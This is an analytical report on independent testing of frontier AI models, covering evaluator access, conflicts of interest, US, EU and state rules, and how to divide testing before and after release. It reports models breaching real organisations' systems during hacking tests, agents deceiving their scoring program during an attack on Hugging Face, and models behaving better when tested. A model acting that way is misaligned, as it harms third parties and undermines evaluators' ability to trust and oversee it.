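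Critics think the limits are too tight. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She said conversations with staff matter because "They tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

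The pilot goes well beyond a week of prompting before launch, and OpenAI had no obligation to accept such critical evaluators. But OpenAI decides which parts of the company they examine. If the most serious problem is in a system that OpenAI has left out of the agreement, the evaluators may never learn about it.

### Who is more independent?

Selected evaluators are usually described as independent, and so are outside testers, but each group depends on the developer in some ways:

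| | Selected evaluators | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses them** | The developer, sometimes down to individual staff | They choose themselves |
| **Who pays them** | Often the developer, in money or free use of the model; otherwise donors or governments | Often nobody; sometimes an employer, a grant or the developer's bug bounty |
| **Who controls publication** | The developer usually reviews the results first and may redact them | Mostly the tester, although a bounty may have secrecy terms |
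| **Who can cut them off** | The developer, by not inviting them again | The developer, by closing an account; nobody, once testers have a model's weights |

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the findings. Some decline, as Transluce has for its pilot. Declining payment removes an obvious conflict of interest, but these evaluators still need the developer's permission to repeat the work next year. Even a government body can lose access. UK AISI, for example, had none to Fable 5.1 before the model's release.

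The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has tried to set minimum conditions for independence in its AEF-1 standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) considers the standard full of loopholes. He objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that no such standard can stop the prospect of future access from influencing current findings. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator hopes the company will hire them and invite them back, and writes a favourable report.

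The objection about future access is the hardest to answer, because an evaluator can follow every rule in a standard and still want to be invited back. That incentive doesn't prove that evaluators soften their findings, and METR's reviewers called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate. But readers see only the reports that evaluators chose to write and the company allowed them to publish. If an evaluator left out a damaging but uncertain result to protect the relationship, nobody outside would know.

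In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that would continue even if an evaluator's conclusions were unflattering. They want companies to limit redactions to a fixed period and a few specific reasons, such as security and privacy. They also write that embedded evaluation should complement wider access for independent researchers, not replace it, even though evaluators would gain from more early access.

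Outside testers have conflicts of interest too. When Anthropic published tests of GLM-5.3, it was testing a competitor's product. A bounty hunter earns more from a flaw that looks serious, and an academic may hope for a grant or a job from the company. Some outside testers also test models for developers before release. FAR.AI, which ranked four companies' models without an invitation in July 2026, had tested GPT-5 for OpenAI before its 2025 launch, though there is no sign that this affected the ranking. The advantage of outside testing is that a developer can't choose all the testers, so if one goes easy on a model, another can try the same test and publish a different result.

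### A clearing house for evaluators

Independent testing is of little use if its results are weak. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure that evaluators' new access to companies produces useful results. In the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, the investigators worked inside OpenAI but could not use the main model. A company can truthfully announce that outsiders have examined its systems even if they saw too little to reach a firm conclusion. To judge such a claim, readers would need to know what evaluators asked for, what they got, which tests they ran and which result would have counted as a failure.

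The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. The US government would create a clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms that met minimum standards. AI companies that opted in would pay a fee into a common system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each job. The memo compares this with car crash tests and company accounts, where the public doesn't rely on the manufacturer's word or on an unaccredited auditor.

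This would weaken the incentive that worries Bak-Coleman, because an auditor that criticised one developer could still get its next assignment from the clearing house, possibly at a different company. Accreditation could also improve the evidence if the standards covered methods as well as conflicts of interest.

However, the fee is optional, so a developer that expected bad results could stay out, or leave after receiving them. The clearing house might have few firms to choose from, since only a handful of organisations can test for risks such as deception or biological misuse. The clearing house would also move some power from companies to the government. The memo raises concerns about growing partisan influence on federal agencies, which could also affect a clearing house under government oversight. An administration that disliked a company could press for a hostile auditor.

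The evaluators' forum has favoured a different remedy. Its letter, published ten days before the memo, leaves companies to engage their own evaluators but asks them to use several at once and let the evaluators disagree in public. When Bak-Coleman criticised the forum's industry ties in an earlier essay, people involved in the forum sent him AEF-1 in response. Rules of this kind are quicker to adopt than a new federal body is to set up, and several evaluators are harder to influence than one. But the developer would still decide who gets access, and only the clearing house would change that.

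### The obstacles for outsiders

People who test a hosted model without an invitation need an account, and the developer can close it. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published the findings of researchers who had reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies. They list account restrictions and blocked requests among the barriers to independent research, and suggest that companies block some requests to prevent researchers from discovering safety problems. That may sometimes be true, but the same blocks also stop criminals. A developer often can't tell a researcher from a criminal, because someone studying whether a chatbot will help to make a poison types much the same words as someone who wants the poison.

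Refusals affect serious safety research more than most other uses, and a researcher who keeps trying after a refusal may lose their account. Prompting a model also reveals little about why it did something, because the developer may hide its raw reasoning and usually hides its internal activity.

Researchers also face legal risks, which according to NTIA include claims of copyright infringement, breach of contract and circumvention of a service's terms. A company might never sue, but a doctoral student with no legal department has to consider the possibility. Some respondents to the agency's consultation proposed a safe harbour for research into AI risks.

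Longpre and a large group of colleagues set out such a proposal in 2024. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. In the technical part, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for that research. Since anyone can claim to be a researcher, the company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for applicants in advance. It could also let anyone it suspends appeal. The group argued that companies' own researcher access programmes were no substitute, because they reach too few people and depend on the company's interests.

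From the start, companies only partly adopted the proposal. OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to some model safety research after seeing an early draft. Anthropic and Meta also offered some legal protection, but kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Those terms give the least protection to researchers whose findings embarrass the company, who need it most. Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is harder for companies to accept, because a mistake could leave a real attacker with a working account.

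Researchers who find a flaw may have nowhere to report it. Many bounties accept only conventional security bugs, and customer-service addresses are poorly suited to reports that a chatbot encourages delusions. In 2025 Longpre, Appel and their co-authors proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and protect the people who report them, and a shared centre to pass reports on. The form would record the system and version tested and how to reproduce the problem. The shared centre matters because one flaw often affects several companies' models. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on models from five companies now has to contact each company, and probably won't contact them all. FLARE-AI, the 2026 design by Longpre and colleagues, develops this idea further.

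Developers have adopted parts of this. Anthropic accepts reports of possible Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne, and is working on its severity scale with other large companies. But a jailbreak programme at one company is much narrower than a shared centre for every kind of flaw. It does not cover bias, bad medical advice or emotional manipulation, which are among the problems outsiders are best placed to notice.

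### Tests that cause harm

Testing a powerful model can itself do damage. In 2026, in incidents separate from the Hugging Face attack, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organisations' computer systems during hacking tests involving the security firm Irregular. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the firm and its clients.

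Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test transcripts after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the cases involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The models got into three organisations' systems through ordinary weaknesses such as weak passwords. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen information, but two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them. The company suspended all hacking tests that might reach the public internet.

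This is a stronger argument for better containment than against early access. OpenAI's own tests led to the attack on Hugging Face, and an outsider who runs a downloaded model with a careless setup could cause the same kind of damage. But evaluators measuring what a model can do often work with its safeguards reduced or removed, so a mistake in the test environment can do more harm than a customer's mistake. Early testing is also concentrated in a few specialised firms, and one fault affected four of the largest AI companies because they used the same supplier.

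The public learned of the fault in stages. Irregular says it told the companies about the breaches in late July, but their disclosures were spread over seven weeks (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies with reporting what happened but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it. In early August, Irregular would not tell a reporter whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Six weeks later, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May.

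## What current laws and official programmes require at each stage

A developer can refuse an evaluator access before release and close an outside tester's account afterwards. Governments could limit this control, but so far they have done little. As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union clearly requires every leading developer to let outsiders test a new model before release. The main US and UK programmes are voluntary, and the EU's detailed rules on outside testing come from a code that companies choose to sign.

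### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the main US federal measure, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic revealed how well Mythos Preview could hack. It directs security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

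The 30 days come before release to those partners, not to the public. A developer that follows the whole plan therefore releases its model in stages, first to the government, then to the partners and finally to everyone else. The government stage has a maximum of 30 days, so three days of access would fit the terms. The order sets no length for the partner stage.

Every step is optional for the developer. The order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so it gives nobody the power to stop a release. It includes no steps for developers after release, such as monitoring, incident reports or new tests when a model changes. It creates a clearinghouse for security flaws that AI can help to find in ordinary software, but not for flaws in the AI models themselves. It mentions independent researchers only as people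 with whom agencies may share their assessments "as appropriate".

The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave excellent help with a biological weapon would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the agencies may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to reveal the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who will pay for some of the work.

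### Ninety days or thirty

Trump had pulled an earlier draft in May, saying it would get in the way of America's lead over China (Roll Call, 2026). The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews before dropping the idea. The order he signed was nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The main change was to the review period. The draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

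The worry about China is partly justified. On several measures of hacking ability, the best Chinese open-weight models trailed the best American ones by about five months. If a review held up a finished model for 90 days, American customers would lose about 60% of that lead. They would lose 20% of it with a 30-day review and about 9% with a 14-day review.

But these figures are close to a worst case. The developer can use the model and work on its successor during the review, so the delay affects customers more than research. If the government tests while the developer is still completing its own checks, the review may cause no delay. But the government would then be testing an unfinished version, so it is hard to avoid both the delay and an outdated test.

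### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News reported that the White House discussed the framework with AI companies on August 4 but had not published it by September 10.

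The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, on grounds that included national security and commercial confidentiality. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

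Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government's list of withheld records includes the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared for early access to a covered model. The first of these dates from June 25, so officials were already clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework.

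The framework may also exclude open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers don't release the code. If this means open-weight models are exempt, the government has concentrated its early testing on the models that are easiest to fix after release. But Protect Democracy has not seen the framework either, so this description may be wrong.

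Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right have asked the White House to publish its AI framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warns that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking benchmark would help developers train for the test and might give attackers ideas. But that does not justify hiding how long reviews last, what developers must hand over or what happens when a model does badly. A secret review can help the government and the developer find flaws, but it gives the public no evidence that a model is safe.

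### How voluntary is it?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market. On June 26 OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it widely as planned, saying the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and the model came out the next day. According to Forlini (2026), Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July.

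Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without any law behind it. In his view, the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Anthropic may even have been legitimate, but he objects to doing this in secret and without limits. A president could, for example, hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give early access to one political party and not the other. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president.

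"Licensing" describes OpenAI's experience fairly well, because the company changed its launch plans and waited for approval. But the wait lasted only 13 days, and two cases in one month are too few to show a settled system. It is also unclear whether a company could safely refuse such a request. If it could not, US officials can already delay a release in practice, but developers don't know what evidence would persuade officials to allow it.

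### CAISI's agreements

Before the order, CAISI had been testing models under agreements with developers. The earliest, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the government access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can take place on classified systems.

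These agreements are broader than the order, since they cover national security risks in general and continue after release. But they are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a launch. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first agreements did not provide for publishing results. CAISI's fullest recent reports concern Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without permission. The public may therefore know more about how those models did in government tests than how American ones did.

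The centre's independence from the White House has also come into question. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Government evaluators have an advantage over contractors because they don't depend on a developer for their pay. But if they answer to the officials who decide which companies get favourable treatment, their results won't be very convincing, whether good or bad.

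### British access

The UK's AI Security Institute also needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. It has no legal power to demand access, delay a launch or make developers act on its findings. After release, it can test a hosted model through an ordinary account or download an open-weight one, with no more rights than any other user. It did not get early access to Fable 5.1, which shows that voluntary access is unreliable.

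In September 2026 the US government reportedly asked developers to let American agencies test new models first. If developers agree without delaying the launch, British evaluators will have less time. For example, if a developer set aside 30 days for outside testing and US agencies used the first 25, the UK institute would have five days, or fewer if the American tests ran late. Testing at the same time would avoid this problem if the developer could support both teams.

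The loss could also matter to developers and Americans, because another government team might not match the UK institute's record of finding jailbreaks.

### The EU's law and code

The EU's AI Act binds developers of the most capable general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developers are based. They must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them fail, and reduce any serious risks to society. The Act lets them do the testing themselves.

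The requirement for outside evaluators comes from the safety and security chapter of the code of practice published in July 2025, which describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in another way that they do.

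Before release, developers that signed the chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well as testing it themselves. There are two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed.
- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

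The second exception is fairly generous. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search, so a developer that advertises for a month and finds nobody can go ahead without outside evaluators. That could happen quite often in fields with few specialists, such as biological weapons. The developer must still explain the absence of outside evaluators in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The office receives this report around the time of release but does not have to approve it.

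The code requires more after release than any of the American or British programmes. Developers must monitor how their models behave in use, for example through user feedback, bug bounties and public reporting channels. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, much more than an ordinary account offers.

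These evaluators also get a form of safe harbour. Developers promise not to sue them, close their accounts or otherwise retaliate because of their tests or publications. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer normally can't use it to delay publication by more than 30 business days.

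However, evaluators have to apply, and each developer sets the criteria for accepting them. These evaluators work after release, but the developer has selected them, so an uninvited hobbyist probably could not rely on the same promises. A developer could also admit only a few friendly laboratories and argue that the number was adequate.

The code sets deadlines for an initial report to the authorities after a serious incident. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Officials should therefore hear about a serious incident while the response is still under way, but only after the developer has connected the incident with its model. OpenAI took nine days to make that connection after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

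The Act's duties for developers began in August 2025, and under its timetable the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to launch a model, and a recall order could not retrieve open weights that people had already downloaded.

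The Act also gives independent scientists a small formal role through a scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. An alert can lead to an official evaluation. Someone who finds a serious flaw after release could take it to the panel instead of relying on the developer to respond.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. At or before each launch, they must also publish a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though a company that used none can comply by reporting that.

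This is much weaker than an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Compulsory disclosure still has some value, because a developer that stops inviting outsiders has to say so, and customers and journalists can compare that developer with its rivals.

After release, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also requires a channel for any member of the public to report such incidents, which gives outside testers a narrow legal role.

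Most flaws that outsiders find would not qualify. The definition covers stolen weights or loss of control that lead to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 meets none of these tests. It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face meets the deception test, since the agents did try to deceive the program that scored them.

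SB 53 addresses models that outsiders can't reach. Large developers must send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers. But this protection does not cover an unaffiliated tester whose account the company closes, and the law gives the state no right to test an internal model.

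New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to a new office in the state's financial regulator within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. Neither state can stop a release under these laws. Both can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations.

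### Proposals in Congress

Three major proposals were before Congress in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. All three would give the federal government power it lacks under the order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

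The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could also examine models in internal use. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models could come out in the meantime.

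Some of the pressure for compulsory rules comes from the industry. In a June 2026 policy paper, OpenAI called for mandatory testing before release. This would probably suit OpenAI, which already pays for such testing, because its competitors would have to pay too. It would also replace sudden requests from officials with rules that a company could plan around. The proposal may still be a good one, but these motives are a reason to look closely at who would set the tests and which companies would have to take them.

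Critics object to the voluntary approach for different reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", as King & Spalding note. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and other Senate Democrats said the administration's lack of clarity was pushing American companies towards cheaper Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

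Gillibrand's complaint complicates the usual claim that regulation slows innovation. A fixed 30-day review is a burden, but a company can plan for it. An unpublished review of uncertain length may be a greater burden, especially if a company can lose its product three days after launch, as Anthropic did. Compulsory approval could still be slow if the regulator had too few skilled evaluators. A law that set a deadline for the government as well as duties for developers would partly address this objection.

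### The regimes compared

| | Before release | After release | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Role for outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US order of June 2026** | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Nothing | Government agencies | Nobody under the order, though officials have used export controls and informal requests | None |
| **CAISI's agreements** | Voluntary tests of national security risks | Further voluntary tests | CAISI and other agencies | Nobody | None |
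| **UK AI Security Institute** | Voluntary tests | Tests by agreement or through public access | The institute | Nobody | None |
| **EU Act and code** | Risk assessment under the Act; independent evaluation under the code, with exceptions | Monitoring, incident reports and access for approved evaluators | The developer and its chosen evaluators; the Commission can also test | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Protection for approved evaluators; alerts through the scientific panel |
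| **California, and New York from January 2027** | Published framework and launch report; outside testing optional | Incident reports | The developer and anyone it invites | Nobody | In California, anyone can report a critical incident |
| **Proposals in Congress** | Evaluations; approval before release under the MONITOR Act | Varies; liability for some harms under the SAFE AI Act | Mainly a new federal regulator, inside companies under the SAFE AI Act | The government | No clear role in the main provisions |

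## How to divide testing effort between the stages

Few of these laws and programmes specify how much testing should happen before a release and how much afterwards. Skilled testers are scarce, so the question matters even to people who want plenty of both. Economists have long studied a similar choice between setting safety standards in advance and making companies pay for the harm they cause.

### Acting before or after harm

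Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Under liability, victims can sue after an accident, and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful. Under regulation, an authority sets a standard that companies must meet beforehand. Shavell thinks the choice depends on four things:

- Who understands the risk better? Liability leaves decisions about precautions to the company, which is an advantage if the company knows more than the authority.
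- Could the company pay for the harm? It has little reason to worry about damages beyond what it owns.
- Would anyone sue? Victims may not be able to trace the harm to its source.
- What does each system cost to run? Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that liability is cheaper in this respect, because regulators have to check companies whether or not anyone gets hurt.

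Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts the second and third points into a formula. A company spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best choice for society minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

But a company with assets *y*, whose victims sue with probability *q*, minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

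where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose an AI company worth $10 billion could cause $100 billion of harm, and victims would manage to sue half the time. The company then takes only as much care as if the harm were $5 billion, a twentieth of the true figure.

Testing only produces information. After release, a developer acts on that information partly out of fear of lawsuits, lost customers and angry governments, which are much the same threats that liability relies on. Those threats do little to prevent a biological attack, because no company could pay for the damage and investigators might never learn which model the attackers had used. Government specialists may also understand the danger better than the developer does. Both points favour testing for such dangers before release. Needless refusals are better left to testing after release, because customers notice them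 and complain, the developer loses sales, and checking every release for every trivial fault would cost a lot.

A company may take too little care even if it could pay damages and victims would always sue. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) consider negligence in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. If the company is very unsure what the court will require, a little more care hardly changes its chance of losing, so it takes too little. If it is only slightly unsure, it tends to take too much, to be safe. A minimum standard set in advance corrects the first mistake but makes the second one worse.

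Kolstad and colleagues recommend combining a minimum standard with the threat of lawsuits only when companies are very unsure what courts will require, expect courts to require far too little, or find additional care very expensive. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the paper, point out that the argument needs one more mild assumption. When both methods are used, the minimum standard should be lower than the ideal level of care, because the threat of a lawsuit will lead companies to take more care than the standard requires. The exception is a harm for which nobody could sue successfully. Kolstad and colleagues suggest that this might happen with a harm so new that its consequences are unclear but possibly catastrophic.

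AI seems to meet the first condition, since courts have barely begun to decide how much testing a careful developer must do. If the reasoning about care also applies to testing, early tests don't need to find everything when good checks will follow. But when later checks won't work, as with a catastrophe or an open-weight release, early tests need to be as thorough as if they were the only check.

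Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, come closer to the problem of testing because their model is about learning. Before a product's release, somebody has to pay for information. After release, information arrives at no direct cost, but the public suffers if the product is bad. The best policy has three thresholds. To use invented numbers, a planner might release a product once it is 90% confident that the product is good, withdraw it if confidence later falls to 60%, and abandon an unreleased product if confidence falls to 50%. A planner who is 75% confident should therefore keep testing an unreleased product but leave a released one on the market.

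This matters for AI because evidence that would justify stopping a launch a week before release can be too weak to justify a withdrawal a week after. The gap between these two standards of evidence is probably narrower for hosted AI models than in Henry and colleagues' model, which treats withdrawal as final. Fable 5, for example, was back within three weeks. In their model, if there are no rules and the company bears none of the harm, it releases the product at once without testing and never withdraws it.

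### New drugs after approval

Drug regulators have decades of experience with both stages. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally wants at least two well-controlled trials before it approves a new drug. But according to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials behind these approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of missing it. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will have the side effect, though their doctors may not realise that the drug caused it.

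*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. New safety problems were found in 71 of them, or 32%. There were 123 safety events: 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings, which are the most prominent kind on a drug's label, and 59 FDA safety announcements. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years. Downing told Pharmacy Times that the findings suggest the FDA takes its duties after approval seriously, but also that many patients take these drugs before the risks become clear.

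These figures support testing drugs after release but give little reason to skip the trials before it. The study covers only drugs that passed the trials, so it can't count the harm that rejected drugs would have caused. The number of withdrawals may be low partly because the trials had already removed the worst drugs. Most of what doctors learned after release changed how they used a drug rather than whether they could use it.

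Drugs approved on less evidence seem to have more safety problems afterwards. Drugs that went through accelerated approval, which allows a decision on less complete evidence, had 2.2 times the rate of later safety events of other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) approved this way between 2011 and 2020 later needed a safety action. That figure is not comparable with Downing's 32% because it includes routine additions to a drug's list of warnings. At most 12 of the 52 drugs had the kinds of event that Downing's study counted.

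If AI testing works like drug review, a fixed launch date may do more damage than a short test. In Downing's study, drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline had 1.9 times the usual rate of later safety events, but drugs it reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate. Perhaps regulators finish quickly when the evidence is clear and make more mistakes when rushing to meet a deadline.

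The FDA has increasingly moved towards evaluating drugs throughout their life, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. It would be natural to recommend the same for AI, but the comparison fails in several ways:

- A drug stays the same after approval, while a developer may change a model or its safeguards every few weeks.
- A side effect strikes at a roughly steady rate. People who discover a jailbreak can use it on purpose and teach it to others.
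- A drug mainly harms the patients who take it, while an AI model can harm people who have never used it.
- A drug can't recognise a clinical trial and behave better until it ends.
- A popular model can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. Many models are also obsolete long before 4.2 years have passed, so researchers might identify a slow harm only after the model that caused it has gone.

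Some of the differences favour AI. A developer can search the records of a hosted model for signs of trouble, while a drug company depends on doctors to report them. The developer can also repair the model for every user at once. But on balance, the comparison with drugs probably makes late discovery look safer than it would be for AI. Nobody can sell a new drug in the United States without passing the first stage, and the trials take years, while selected evaluators of AI models often get days to test them.

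### One hundred tester-weeks

An example with invented numbers helps to show what the division depends on. Suppose a developer can pay for 100 tester-weeks, each the work of one tester for one week. There is a 5% chance that its new model has a grave flaw, which would do 10,000 units of harm, so the expected loss is 500 units. If testers spend *w* weeks on the model before release, they catch the flaw, if it exists, with probability

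1 − e^(−*w*/20).

The first weeks are the most productive. Twenty weeks give a 63% chance of catching the flaw, and another 20 raise it only to 86%. Each week spent after release saves 5 units, by finding ordinary flaws sooner. The total saving is therefore

500(1 − e^(−*w*/20)) + 5(100 − *w*).

The developer should keep moving weeks to the period before release until one more week there saves only as much as it would afterwards:

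25e^(−*w*/20) = 5.

This gives *w* = 20 ln 5, or about 32 weeks of testing before release and 68 after. The testers then have an 80% chance of catching the grave flaw before release, and the total saving is about 739 units. Doing all the testing after release would save 500 units, and doing it all before release would save 497, both about a third less than the split.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

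| Assumption changed | Weeks before release | Chance of catching the grave flaw before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 80% |
| Withdrawing the model would save half the loss | 18 | 60% |
| The developer acts on only half of the grave flaws testers find | 18 | 60% |
| The chance of a grave flaw is 0.5% | 0 | 0% |
| The grave flaw would do 100,000 units of harm | 78 | 98% |
| Each week after release saves only 1 unit | 64 | 96% |

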